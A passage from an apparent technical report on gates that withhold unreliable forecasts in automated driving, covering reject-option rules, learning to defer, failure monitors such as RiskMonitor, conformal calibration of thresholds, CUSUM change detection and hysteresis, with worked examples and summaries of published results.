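where f(x) is the forecast, Y is what happens, and c is in the same units as the loss. With squared error, the best possible forecast is the average outcome for inputs like x, and its expected loss is the variance of the outcomes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) therefore rejects an input when this variance exceeds c.

The variance version is risky in unfamiliar conditions because it assumes that the forecast is already the best possible one. For any other forecast, the expected loss has a further term:

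E[(f(x) − Y)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (f(x) − E[Y | x])².

On Waymo footage, BADAS-3.0 estimated speeds at about 0.76 of their true values, a bias that the variance rule doesn't account for. For a car travelling at 15 metres per second, the model would return 11.4. If the true speeds in similar clips have a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance is 0.25. If withholding the estimate is as bad as an error of 2 metres per second, c is 4, so the variance rule uses the estimate. But the full expected loss is 0.25 + 3.6² = 13.2, more than three times the loss from abstaining. The ten-clip correction raises the estimate to about 14.6 and lowers the expected loss to about 0.4, so the car should use the corrected estimate.

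Chow's threshold is optimal only when the probabilities or expected losses are exact. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against applying it directly to confidence scores estimated from data. Developers have to train the best estimator they can and then choose the threshold by experiment.

### Predicting the error of a frozen model

The simplest recipe leaves the forecasting model alone. Developers freeze it, run it on recorded clips and measure the error e of each forecast against what happened next. They then train a small network g to predict that error from the latent representation z by minimizing

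(g(z) − e)².

The labels can be computed without a human annotator when the recording contains the next few seconds. Wiederer and colleagues trained their error head this way, alongside the Gaussian mixture that supplied their novelty score. Training with squared loss pushes g(z) towards the average forecast error e for inputs with representation z. This average is the expected loss in Chow's rule, provided that e measures the harm an error causes and not only its length in metres. Some researchers instead train the head to rank cases by error, but its output then can't be compared with c because it doesn't estimate the expected loss.

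Models make smaller errors on recordings they have trained on than on new ones, so labels from the training set can teach the gate to expect errors that are too small or of the wrong kind. Held-out recordings avoid this problem, but developers usually have far fewer of them, and failures are rare even in large collections.

### Training the forecaster and the gate together

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained the predictor and the gate as one network. The user chooses a target coverage C, and the network learns which cases to leave out. It has three output heads: the prediction f, a selection value g between 0 and 1 for each case, and an auxiliary prediction h that only serves training. In the notation of this report, the loss for f and g is

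L = Σ_i g(x_i) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) / Σ_i g(x_i) + λ · max(0, C − φ)²,

where φ is the average of g over the training cases. The first part is the selective risk, and the second penalizes coverage below the target.

Suppose four clips have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.4, and the target coverage C is 0.75. Accepting all four gives a risk of 1.0. Setting g to zero for the last clip lowers the risk to 0.2 without a penalty. Keeping only the first clip would lower the risk to 0.1, but coverage would fall to 0.25 and the penalty would be 2.5 if λ is 10. The auxiliary head trains on all four clips, so the layers it shares with f and g still learn from the clip the gate rejects.

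The network learns from only the ordinary labels for the prediction task, without labels for which cases it should reject. Geifman and El-Yaniv reported that it achieved a better trade-off between risk and coverage than earlier methods on several classification and regression datasets.

Chow's rule sets a penalty for abstaining and lets coverage vary, whereas SelectiveNet sets the coverage. A fixed coverage is awkward for a car because the share of forecasts worth withholding depends on the weather and the road. Training the gate jointly with the forecasting model also changes the forecasts, so the carmaker would have to retest the model after every change to the gate. Freezing the model avoids this, which may be why the recent systems described below all train the gate separately.

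### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed cost, but if a driver takes over, the result depends on how well the driver handles that situation. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, includes the other decision-maker's errors in the loss. If m is that person's answer and c the cost of handing over, the loss for a case is

- ℓ(f(x), y) if the system keeps the decision;
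- ℓ(m, y) + c if it defers.

Suppose that in heavy rain the model is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and the driver in 30 per cent, and that c is 0.1. Chow's rule would abstain, since 0.2 is greater than 0.1. The deferral rule adds c to the driver's error rate and keeps the forecast, since 0.2 is less than 0.4.

Training needs two labels for each case, the actual outcome and the answer from the decision-maker the system can defer to. The loss jumps whenever the system switches between keeping a case and deferring it, so it gives no useful gradient. *DeferredSeg* (2026), a paper on medical images, describes the usual remedy of training on a smooth substitute loss whose minimum leads to the same decisions. Developers can train the predictor and the deferral rule together, or add the deferral rule in a second stage, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes.

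Recordings of ordinary driving do not supply the driver's label, because they show what drivers did while already in control and provide little evidence of how a supervising driver would respond to a sudden handover. A system that collects handover data in use observes the driver's response only when it defers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this kind of selective feedback with a language model and human experts of limited capacity, where the penalty for deferring depends on how busy the experts are. Drivers also change during a journey, so a deferral rule trained on alert drivers could hand control to tired ones. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites a test-track experiment by Figalová and colleagues that used brain recordings to study fatigue and mental underload in conditionally automated driving.

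### Training on added outliers

Developers can also add unfamiliar examples to the training set. They take clips from another camera or country, paint fog or foreign objects into ordinary footage, or hold back one type of manoeuvre. They label normal clips 0 and outliers 1, and train the gate to output a probability q that a clip is an outlier. A common loss is −log(1 − q) for normal clips and −log q for outliers.

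Arnez and colleagues' soiled-camera monitor learned from unfamiliar examples in this way. Researchers have also used outliers to change the model itself. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) cites He and colleagues, who fine-tuned a YOLO object detector on images just outside its training distribution to stop it from reporting objects that were not there.

Outlier labels record where a clip came from, regardless of whether the forecast failed. A foggy clip that the model handled well still counts as an outlier, so the gate learns to reject it. Developers can fix this by running the forecasting model on the outliers and using its errors as labels. If the fog was added to a recorded clip, the original recording still provides the true path, though a driver in real fog would probably have slowed down.

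Choosing the outliers is harder. Wiederer and colleagues fitted their novelty score to familiar data alone because unfamiliar scenes are rare and mostly unavailable during training. A gate trained on fog and snow may learn to recognize those conditions but fail to flag a new kind of road user.

### RiskMonitor: will the planned path hit something?

An end-to-end planner is a network that turns camera images into a planned path for the car. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built RiskMonitor, also called CATPlan, to predict failures in four such planners (UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive). It estimates the probability that the planned path will lead to a collision within three seconds.

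RiskMonitor-T takes as input tokens, the lists of numbers that the planner computes just before it outputs its paths. There is one planning token for the car and one motion token for each road user. The monitor compares them by cross-attention, which weights each road user by its relevance to the plan. Another version, RiskMonitor-G, adds 119 numbers for each road user, mostly the distances between its predicted positions and the car's planned ones. It also scores each road user separately and adds the highest score to the result, because a collision with any one of them is enough for the plan to fail.

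The labels come from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. Xiong and colleagues compared each planned path with the recorded positions of other road users, and labelled it a collision if it came within one metre of any of them. These collisions were hypothetical, because a human was driving. Between 7.4 and 8.1 per cent of the plans counted as collisions. The planners' own collision loss is a poor measure of severity because it measures how far the bounding boxes overlap but ignores speed. The researchers therefore predicted only whether the loss was above zero.

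They trained four copies of the monitor, each on all the collisions and a quarter of the safe plans, and averaged the outputs. The loss was the focal loss,

−α(1 − p)² log p,

where p is the probability given to the correct answer and α is a weight for the class. A case with p = 0.9 gets a factor of 0.01 and one with p = 0.5 a factor of 0.25, so the many easy cases count for little.

On 150 scenes outside the training set, RiskMonitor-G reached an AUROC between 0.903 and 0.908 on the four planners, and RiskMonitor-T between 0.824 and 0.876. A simple rule that checks whether the planner's own predicted boxes overlap reached 0.716 to 0.786. The rule was usually right when it flagged a plan, but it gave a score of zero to about half of the collisions. General measures of uncertainty did worse; on UniAD, the spread of planned endpoints across five separately trained planners reached 0.599.

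The false alarms are a serious limitation. RiskMonitor-G warned of 34 to 54 per cent of the collision episodes, depending on the planner, at one false alarm every two minutes, and of 71 to 84 per cent at one every 30 seconds. The test recordings total only 50 minutes, which is far too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

Xiong and colleagues then used the monitor to trigger braking in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders realistic camera images of dangerous situations. The car braked to a standstill as soon as the risk crossed a threshold. They ran each of 20 combinations of scene and scenario 50 times. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, with UniAD as the planner.

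| Scenario | No monitor | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Oncoming road user | 85.2 | 43.6 | 55.6 | 81.6 |
| Road user from the side | 70.0 | 30.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| Average | 63.9 | 26.5 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

These are large reductions, but every scenario was dangerous, so the tests did not penalise unnecessary braking. The comparison also lacks a control car that brakes from the start of every run. A control of this kind did very well in the BADAS-3.0 tests. On the validation scenes, the thresholds for RiskMonitor-G flagged between 6 and 20 per cent of the safe moments, and a car that stopped this often in ordinary traffic would be a hazard.

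### A driver-monitoring gate with a forecast of the driver's state

*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi et al., 2026) applies a learned gate to a model that monitors the driver. The model uses heart rate, skin conductance and a short video of the driver to classify the demand on the driver as low or high, and takes about 3 milliseconds per prediction. The dangerous error is accepting a "low" prediction when demand is high.

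The gate's inputs are the model's confidence, the margin between its two answers, the quality of the body signals, and the disagreement between predictions made with and without those signals. The gate is trained to predict whether the model's answer is correct, as judged by the dataset's demand labels, and training weights each case by how serious an error would be. It then estimates the probability that a new answer is correct. If this probability falls below a threshold, the system abstains and triggers a warning, or in some settings consults a large vision-language model, which takes 8.6 seconds.

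The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest average utility on separate calibration data. Utility rises with each correct accepted answer and falls with each error, abstention and delay. It falls most when the model misses high demand. This is in effect Chow's rule with unequal penalties and an estimated probability.

| | Accept every answer | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 100% | 84.4% |
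| High demand accepted as low | 17.4% | 5.3% |
| High demand withheld | 0% | 12.7% |
| High demand missed or withheld | 17.4% | 18.0% |

The last three rows show shares of all high-demand cases. The gate turned most of the dangerous errors into abstentions, but it did not increase the share of high-demand cases that the system recognized. Whether this makes the driver safer depends on the warning given when the system abstains. The published rates also imply that the gate withheld about 40 per cent of the low-demand cases, so many warnings would be unnecessary. Still, at the same coverage, the gate left fewer high-demand cases accepted as low than abstaining at random, which left 14.7 per cent, or a plain confidence threshold, which left 10.3 per cent.

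Qiu and colleagues then added a forecast of the driver's state. A second network uses the recent history of the model's features to predict the next few steps, including the chance of high demand and the chance that the model will be wrong. The labels for these predictions come from later windows of the same recordings. The network also estimates the penalty for each possible action, using labels the researchers computed from the known answers.

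Predicting whether an error would occur within the next five steps worked well, with an AUROC of 0.949. Adding this error forecast to the gate lowered the share of high-demand cases accepted as low demand from 7.2 to 5.1 per cent, but raised the share either missed or withheld from 11.0 to 11.4 per cent. In a stricter test on the hardest combinations of participant and scenario, the gate without the forecast did better on both measures. The dataset is a further reason for doubt, because the driver's scenario alone predicted the demand label almost as well as the full model did.

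### A perception gate that compares two networks

Zimmermann and colleagues predicted failures of YOLOv8, a network that detects objects in single images. Their perception gate predicts whether the detector has missed a person. It involves no forecast, but a pedestrian whom the detector misses may also be absent from a forecast.

The score s is computed from two inputs, the detector's internal features at three image scales and 768 numbers from DINO, a foundation model trained on images without human labels. Trained layers turn each input into a list of 64 numbers, and s is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The layers on the detector's side can also use the DINO features, so the two lists are not fully independent.

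The labels come from COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects. An image is labeled unsafe if the detector missed at least one marked person, and safe otherwise. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with (1 − s)/2 as the predicted probability that the image is unsafe.

The gate measures the angle between two lists of 64 numbers and accepts an image only if the cosine exceeds 0.843. Two random lists of this length are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine rarely more than 0.25 from zero. The gate would therefore reject an input that turned both lists into noise, whereas an ordinary classifier might accept it.

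Zimmermann and colleagues compared the gate with novelty scores fitted to the detector's features on safe images. They set each threshold to reject 5 per cent of the safe photographs, then applied the same threshold to six unfamiliar collections: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. The table shows how well each score separated safe from unsafe images, and the percentage of people the detector found in the accepted images.

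| Gate | AUROC, photographs | AUROC, unfamiliar images | People found, photographs | People found, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Learned angle | 0.929 | 0.803 | 84.5% | 34.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.543 | 0.689 | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| Distance from main directions of variation (ViM) | 0.533 | 0.662 | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| Feature correlations (GRAM) | 0.525 | 0.524 | 65.4% | 29.8% |

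On familiar photographs, the learned gate predicted failures far better than the novelty scores, which were barely better than guessing. This fits the earlier finding that many errors occur on ordinary inputs. The learned gate had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on examples of failure and the novelty scores did not. However, a network trained on the same failure labels with DINO features alone raised the share of people found to only 69.1 per cent, so the labels do not explain the whole gain.

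### Failures missing from the training data

The main objection to all these gates is that they learn from recorded failures, while the most worrying failures may be of a kind nobody has recorded. The results for unfamiliar images partly support this objection, as the learned gate's AUROC fell from 0.929 to 0.803 while the nearest-neighbour score's rose from 0.543 to 0.689. The learned gate was still ahead on average, but ViM did better on sketches, where the detector found 34.1 per cent of people in the images ViM accepted and 29.5 per cent in those the learned gate accepted.

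The score still separated safe from unsafe images fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.803, but the threshold was less reliable. The detector missed about two thirds of the people in the unfamiliar images that the gate accepted. The gate had lost its calibration, as Qiu and colleagues' gate did on new combinations of participant and scenario.

RiskMonitor has a similar weakness. When Xiong and colleagues plotted UniAD's planning tokens in two dimensions, tokens from different drives formed separate clusters. Some test tokens that the monitor had wrongly flagged as collisions fell in a gap in the training data. They tried mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and which others had found helpful with unfamiliar data. It brought no clear benefit to RiskMonitor-T and removed most of RiskMonitor-G's advantage.

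A gate that takes its inputs from the model can also miss hazards that the model has not detected. Between 10.6 and 20.7 per cent of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. At a threshold that flagged 10 per cent of safe plans, RiskMonitor-G caught 79 per cent of UniAD's collisions with detected objects and 17.5 per cent of those with undetected ones. For VAD, the figures were 70 and 75 per cent, so the problem depends on the planner. UniAD passes only tracked objects to its later stages, whereas the monitor for VAD receives the 100 most confident candidates.

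The usual reply is to combine a failure score with a novelty score and withhold the forecast if either is too high:

withhold if g(z) > θ₁ or s(z) > θ₂.

The two-number example from the previous section shows why this could work. Suppose the error head has learned that the error in metres is 0.5 + 0.2 times the first number. It predicts an error of 1.1 metres at (3,0) but only 0.5 metres at (0,2), the same as at the centre of the training data. It has not learned to predict a larger error at (0,2) because almost no training examples lay that far out in the second direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 2.25 at (3,0) and 16 at (0,2). If the gate withholds forecasts with a predicted error above 1 metre or a squared distance above 9, the failure score withholds the forecast at (3,0) and the novelty score withholds the one at (0,2).

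There is little evidence from driving. Wiederer and colleagues report that their two modules beat earlier methods by 2.8 per cent at detecting unfamiliar scenes and by 10.1 per cent at estimating forecast errors. These results are for separate tasks and do not measure how many bad forecasts a gate using both scores would stop. Neither RiskMonitor nor the perception gate was tested with an added novelty score.

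Combining the scores can also withhold more good forecasts. If each score alone withholds 5 per cent of them, together they withhold between 5 and 10 per cent. On the familiar photographs, where novelty scores did about as well as guessing, adding one would mostly have increased the false alarms. Combining the scores is worthwhile only if the car meets unfamiliar conditions often enough, or failures in them are severe enough, to justify the lost forecasts.

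Developers can train a model to predict the loss from several novelty scores instead of setting two thresholds. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues did this in work that Zimmermann and colleagues cite. The training data must include examples in which unfamiliar conditions caused errors. If the model trains only on familiar recordings, where novelty has little to do with failure, it will learn to give the novelty scores almost no weight.

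## Setting the threshold and deciding over time

The simplest way to choose a gate's threshold is to run the gate on familiar recordings the developers kept out of training, sort the scores, and put the threshold at a high quantile. With 10,000 held-out scores and a target of 5 per cent rejected, the threshold is the 9,500th smallest score. Using the training recordings would set the threshold too low, because a score fitted to them is lower for them than for new recordings of the same kind.

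### False alarms per hour

A gate that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If it rejects 5 per cent of familiar windows (the clips behind each decision), it makes 1,800 rejections an hour. Rejecting 0.1 per cent reduces that to 36. Many published results, including several described above, use a threshold that passes 95 per cent of familiar inputs, which in a car would mean 1,800 rejections an hour.

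A stricter limit on false alarms lets more failures through. *TRIM* (2026) measures this trade-off for a monitor of 3D object detection, setting each threshold so that the monitor catches a given share of the cases it should flag. When the best version caught half of these cases, it also flagged 24 per cent of the cases it should have passed. This false-alarm rate was 50 per cent when it caught 80 per cent, and 76 per cent when it caught 95 per cent.

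These rates treat every window as a separate event, but neighbouring windows are nearly the same. Two-second clips taken a tenth of a second apart share 1.9 seconds of video, so spray from a lorry that raises one score will probably raise the next twenty. The 1,800 rejections could be 90 two-second interruptions or a single three-minute tunnel. The car would go without a forecast for the same total time in both cases, but the driver would notice more interruptions in the first. Developers therefore have to count episodes as well as rejections, for example by treating rejections less than a second apart as one episode.

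The overlap also means there is less independent calibration data than the number of windows implies. An hour of driving gives 36,000 windows but only 1,800 clips that do not overlap, and far fewer distinct situations. The 36 highest scores in that hour may all come from the same tunnel, in which case a threshold set to reject 0.1 per cent of windows depends on one place. Adding new drives therefore helps much more than adding windows from the same drive.

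### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for choosing thresholds with a guarantee that holds for a finite sample, whatever the data's distribution. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works for a gate as follows.

1. Set aside n familiar cases that played no part in training the forecasting model or the score.
2. Compute their scores and sort them.
3. Choose the share α of familiar cases that the gate may reject, and calculate k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, rounding up.
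4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold θ, and withhold a forecast when its score exceeds θ.

The guarantee is

P(s_new ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest k is at least k/(n + 1). With 99 cases and α = 0.05, k is 95. With 500 cases and α = 0.001, k is 501, which is more than the number of scores, so the guarantee holds only if the gate never rejects anything. A limit of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999 calibration cases.

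The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new cases. With 99 calibration cases, the long-run rejection rate of a particular gate could easily be 3 or 7 per cent instead of 5. The guarantee also does not hold for each kind of input separately, as *Robust Validation* (2020) points out. If a sixth of the driving is at night, a gate that rejects 2 per cent of windows by day and 20 per cent at night still meets a 5 per cent limit.

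A threshold calibrated on familiar cases limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many bad forecasts the gate will catch. To limit misses, developers have to calibrate on failures. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) does this for a monitor that warns a pilot before an aircraft exceeds a safety limit. The researchers built the monitor from 50 unsafe trajectories, repeated this with ten different datasets, and tested on 500 trajectories. The share of unsafe trajectories without a timely alert stayed below the chosen limit. With 50 examples, however, the lowest miss rate such a rule can guarantee without sounding the alert all the time is 1 in 51, about 2 per cent.

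Developers can avoid the problem of overlapping windows by calibrating on whole drives. They take the highest score from each familiar drive and apply the same four steps to these maxima. With 99 drives and α = 0.05, the chance that a new drive of the same kind contains any false alarm is at most 5 per cent. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for robots, using a threshold that changes during the task because the scores of successful runs do too. Car journeys have no common timetable, so a fixed threshold seems more practical for cars.

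### When the guarantee lapses

The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Consecutive windows from one drive are not exchangeable because each resembles its neighbours. A new case from conditions that differ from those in the calibration data is not exchangeable with the calibration cases either.

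Short-range dependence causes only a small error when the calibration record is much longer than the dependence lasts. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) simulated series in which each error depended on the previous t steps. The shortfall from the target probability grew roughly in proportion to t/n, where n is the number of calibration points, and they proved a similar bound for a broad class of processes whose statistics do not change over time. If scores stay correlated for 30 seconds, t is 300 windows, and an hour of calibration gives t/n of about 0.8 per cent. An error of that order would matter little with a 5 per cent limit but would be about eight times a limit of 0.1 per cent.

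The method can still fail badly in practice. *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring* (2026) reports a negative result from trying to predict loss of grip in motor racing. It attributes the failure partly to using ordinary split conformal calibration on strongly correlated data, and it considers a flag rate of 15 to 30 per cent disqualifying on its own. The data included only 14 incidents, all from one race, which is too few to tell a working detector from noise.

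Changed conditions are a more serious problem. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss in the promised probability by

(1/(n + 1)) Σ_i d_TV(Z, Zⁱ),

where Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new case and calibration case i swapped. The total variation distance d_TV is 0 when the two sequences have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions do not overlap. Suppose the developers calibrated on 900 clear-weather cases and 100 foggy ones, and the car is now in fog. If fog looks nothing like clear weather, the bound allows a loss of 900/1,001, or about 90 percentage points, so almost nothing remains of the guarantee.

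Barber and colleagues also let each calibration case have a weight chosen in advance. Giving the clear-weather cases a weight of zero restores the guarantee in fog, but it leaves only 100 cases and requires the car to detect fog. For gradual drift, they suggest weights that decline as cases get older. On Australian electricity data, the unweighted method stayed far below its 90 per cent target for a long stretch, while the weighted method stayed close to it.

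A novelty gate should reject more than 5 per cent of windows in conditions the model has never seen, so the lapse in its rejection limit is partly intended. The extra rejections are harmful only when the new conditions do not affect the forecasts, as with the nuScenes camera, on which BADAS-3.0 still estimated speeds well. It is more dangerous for a limit on misses to lapse, because the gate's output does not show that misses have increased.

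Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured such a lapse with a frozen object detector. They used conformal risk control, which applies the same idea to an average loss, to set a confidence threshold at which the detector would miss at most 20 per cent of objects. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Separate calibration for night brought the misses back within the limit, but the detector then reported between 43 and 117 false objects per image. Calibrating separately also requires the car to recognize the conditions, and the researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

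Taylor and colleagues propose instead that the user choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, much as in Chow's rule. The detector should then keep a detection when its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 10 per cent when λ = 9. This works only if the probabilities remain accurate in bad weather, so it does not solve the problem of distribution shift.

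### Calibrated safety prediction

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) applied conformal calibration to forecasts from camera images. Their systems predict the probability that a vehicle will be safe a set number of frames later, for example that a racing car will still be on the track. They tested the systems on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane.

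Their calibration bounds the error in the predicted probability. It sorts held-out predictions by size and divides them into bins with equal numbers of cases. It then repeatedly draws random samples from each bin and computes the difference between each sample's average predicted probability and the share of its cases that turned out safe. A high quantile of these differences becomes the bin's error bound c. If the predicted chance of safety is 0.80 and c is 0.09, the system reports an interval from 0.71 to 0.89. With a target of 95 per cent, the bounds contained the measured errors in 96 per cent of cases for both simulated systems and 99 per cent for the physical car.

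The interval's guarantee covers the average error of another sample from the same bin, so it does not bound the error for an individual clip. It also requires independent trajectories from the same source as the calibration data.

Mao and colleagues treat two kinds of shift separately. In some of their systems, one network predicts future images and another, the evaluator, classifies them as safe or unsafe. The predicted images can be blurred or distorted even when the vehicle is doing something familiar. The system therefore makes several altered copies of each image and averages the evaluator's outputs. Without new labels, it then adjusts the evaluator's weights by one gradient step to push the average further towards safe or unsafe. On 500 distorted images per system, the share of unsafe cases classified as safe fell from 53 to 7 per cent for the racing car, from 22 to 17 per cent for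 the cart and from 18 to 9 per cent for the physical car.

The method relies on the conformal intervals becoming wider for unfamiliar trajectories. This is a weak defence, because the system stores one value of c for each bin and does not recalculate it on the road. An interval can widen only if the predicted probability moves into a bin with a larger c. If the model is confidently wrong about a new kind of bend, its prediction will stay in the usual bin and get the usual interval. The test images all came from the image predictor, so the results do not show how well the method handles new trajectories.

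### Adding up evidence over time

A gate that evaluates each window separately cannot distinguish a brief disturbance from a lasting change. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up evidence from successive windows.

Suppose observations have the probability density f₀ in familiar conditions and f₁ after a shift. The increment s_t = log(f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t)) is positive when observation x_t fits the shifted conditions better. If the shift began at step k, the evidence for it at step t is s_k + … + s_t. The detector does not know k, so it uses the starting point that gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. At each new step, it can either add the increment to the previous best sum or discard that sum and start again from zero. This gives

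W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + s_t),

and the alarm sounds when W_t reaches a chosen level.

The table shows an alarm level of 5, with increments of +1 during a lasting shift and −1 in familiar conditions.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting shift: increment | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Lasting shift: W | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (alarm) |
| Single spike: increment | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
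| Single spike: W | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At ten decisions a second, the lasting shift sets off the alarm after half a second. The single spike does not set it off, but two such spikes with one normal step between them would, because W would go from 3 to 2 and then to 5.

Developers rarely know f₁, so they usually replace the logarithm with a novelty or failure score minus a fixed offset. The offset has to lie between the average score in familiar conditions and the average score after the shift. If it is too low, W will climb until the alarm sounds during ordinary driving, and if it is too high, W will keep falling back to zero after the shift.

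Raising the alarm level makes false alarms much rarer and lengthens the delay only a little. If each increment on familiar inputs is independently −1 with probability 0.8 and +1 with probability 0.2, an alarm level of 5 gives a false alarm every 2,265 steps on average, just under four minutes. With a level of 8, the interval rises to about four hours, and a lasting shift is detected only 0.3 seconds later.

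Overlapping windows make this calculation much too optimistic, because high scores tend to occur in consecutive windows. The same problem affects a simpler rule that raises the alarm when at least m of the last n windows exceed the threshold. If each window has an independent 5 per cent chance of exceeding it, at least three of five will do so 0.12 per cent of the time, or about 42 times an hour. If the five windows always agree, the rate is still 5 per cent, or 1,800 times an hour. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests rules of this type, including a version that gives older results less weight, on a driving model that can replan every 100 milliseconds. The test had only 92 cases and compared the alarms with human judgements of whether the model's plan matched its stated reasoning, so it does not show whether the rules make driving safer.

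### A change detector for path prediction

In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) built a cumulative-sum detector for models that predict the paths of other vehicles. It monitors the model's past errors, which become known once the vehicles have moved. "Latent" in the title refers to hidden modes of error, not to the network's latent representation, which the detector doesn't use.

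Prediction errors rise and fall even in familiar traffic, so a detector built for a constant error level would raise false alarms at every busy junction. Guo and Su describe errors in familiar traffic with a hidden Markov model. At each step the traffic is in one of two unobserved modes, low-error or high-error, each with its own distribution of errors. The next mode depends only on the current one. When the model was fitted to real recordings, the probability of switching modes at each step ranged from 0.15 for vehicles following each other on a motorway to 0.91 in areas crowded with pedestrians. Guo and Su describe the high-error mode as lasting several steps, which fits the motorway figure. In the crowded areas, a mode lasts only 1.1 steps on average, so the model may be capturing rapid fluctuation there instead of distinct traffic situations.

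The detector groups errors into blocks of 50 and looks at pairs of consecutive errors, x_t = (e_(t−1), e_t). Pairs retain information about the order of the errors. For example, low-low-high-high and low-high-low-high contain the same errors, but the pairs differ. The detector then measures the distance D between the pairs in the block and those in familiar data, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

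D² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

X and X′ are random pairs from the block, Y and Y′ are random pairs from the familiar data, and k is a similarity that is 1 when the two pairs being compared are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. D is zero when the block and the familiar data have the same distribution. The cumulative sum adds D − ζ for each block, where the offset ζ is 0.05.

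The guarantees assume that familiar errors follow the hidden Markov model, with every switch between modes possible, and that errors after the shift follow another such model. The two models' distributions of pairs must differ by more than ζ, which developers cannot check for a shift they have never seen. Also, the reference comes from the predictor's training data, where errors tend to be smaller, so ordinary driving could look like a shift.

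Under these assumptions, Guo and Su bound the worst-case average delay by

m·b/(√d − √a)² + m·√d/(√d − √a),

where m is the block length, b the alarm level and d the distance after the shift minus ζ. The term a reflects sampling noise and shrinks as blocks get longer. The average time to a false alarm is at least m·exp(q·b) for some positive constant q. Raising b therefore lengthens the delay bound in proportion but the time between false alarms exponentially, as in the simple example above. The formula for a gives at least 0.20 when blocks have 50 steps, and the delay bound grows without limit as d falls towards a. The theorem consequently promises little for subtle shifts.

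Guo and Su tested the detector on recordings from US motorways (NGSIM), Boston and Singapore (nuScenes), and dense traffic in Beijing (ApolloScape). The table compares it with the best earlier change detector and with a score computed from each error separately. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar cases that a method flags when its threshold catches 95 per cent of shifted cases.

| Recordings | AUROC: single errors | AUROC: earlier detector | AUROC: Guo and Su | False alarms: earlier detector | False alarms: Guo and Su |
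|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 36% | 24% |
| nuScenes | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 43% | 31% |
| ApolloScape | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 51% | 39% |

At similar false-alarm rates, the detector also cut the delay by 15 to 35 per cent compared with earlier methods. When errors had more extreme values than under the Gaussian model, its delay rose by at most 18 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the best earlier detector.

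The gains from combining errors over time are large, but the shifts were artificial. The researchers moved points on recorded paths by up to one metre, half a metre on average, while keeping speeds and accelerations plausible. This more than doubled the prediction error, but the resulting errors may not resemble those that real snow or unfamiliar behaviour would cause.

The reported delays of about 17 steps are also hard to interpret. The detector as described can sound an alarm only at the end of a 50-step block, although the paper mentions sliding-window updates, which may explain the difference. The paper gives the delays at an average time to false alarm of "≈ 2" without stating the unit, so readers cannot convert the results into false alarms per hour.

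The detector also has to wait for each outcome. If a forecast covers the next three seconds, its full error is known only three seconds later, and the detector then needs more steps to gather evidence. This delay may be acceptable for snowfall or a new city, but a warning about a sudden hazard would come too late, so a gate would still need a score computed from the current input.

### Hysteresis

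Guo and Su's procedure stops at the first alarm, but a car also needs a rule for when to resume using forecasts. If the gate opens and closes at the same threshold, a score near it can switch the gate back and forth several times a second. Hysteresis prevents much of this by requiring a stronger signal to open the gate than to keep it open.

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses hysteresis in a four-legged walking robot with a depth camera. A small network scores the reliability of the camera image from 0 to 1. A closed gate opens when the score reaches 0.8, and an open gate closes when it falls below 0.5. For the sequence 0.90, 0.48, 0.55, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85, a single threshold of 0.5 would switch the gate four times. With hysteresis, the gate switches twice, closing at 0.48 and reopening at 0.85.

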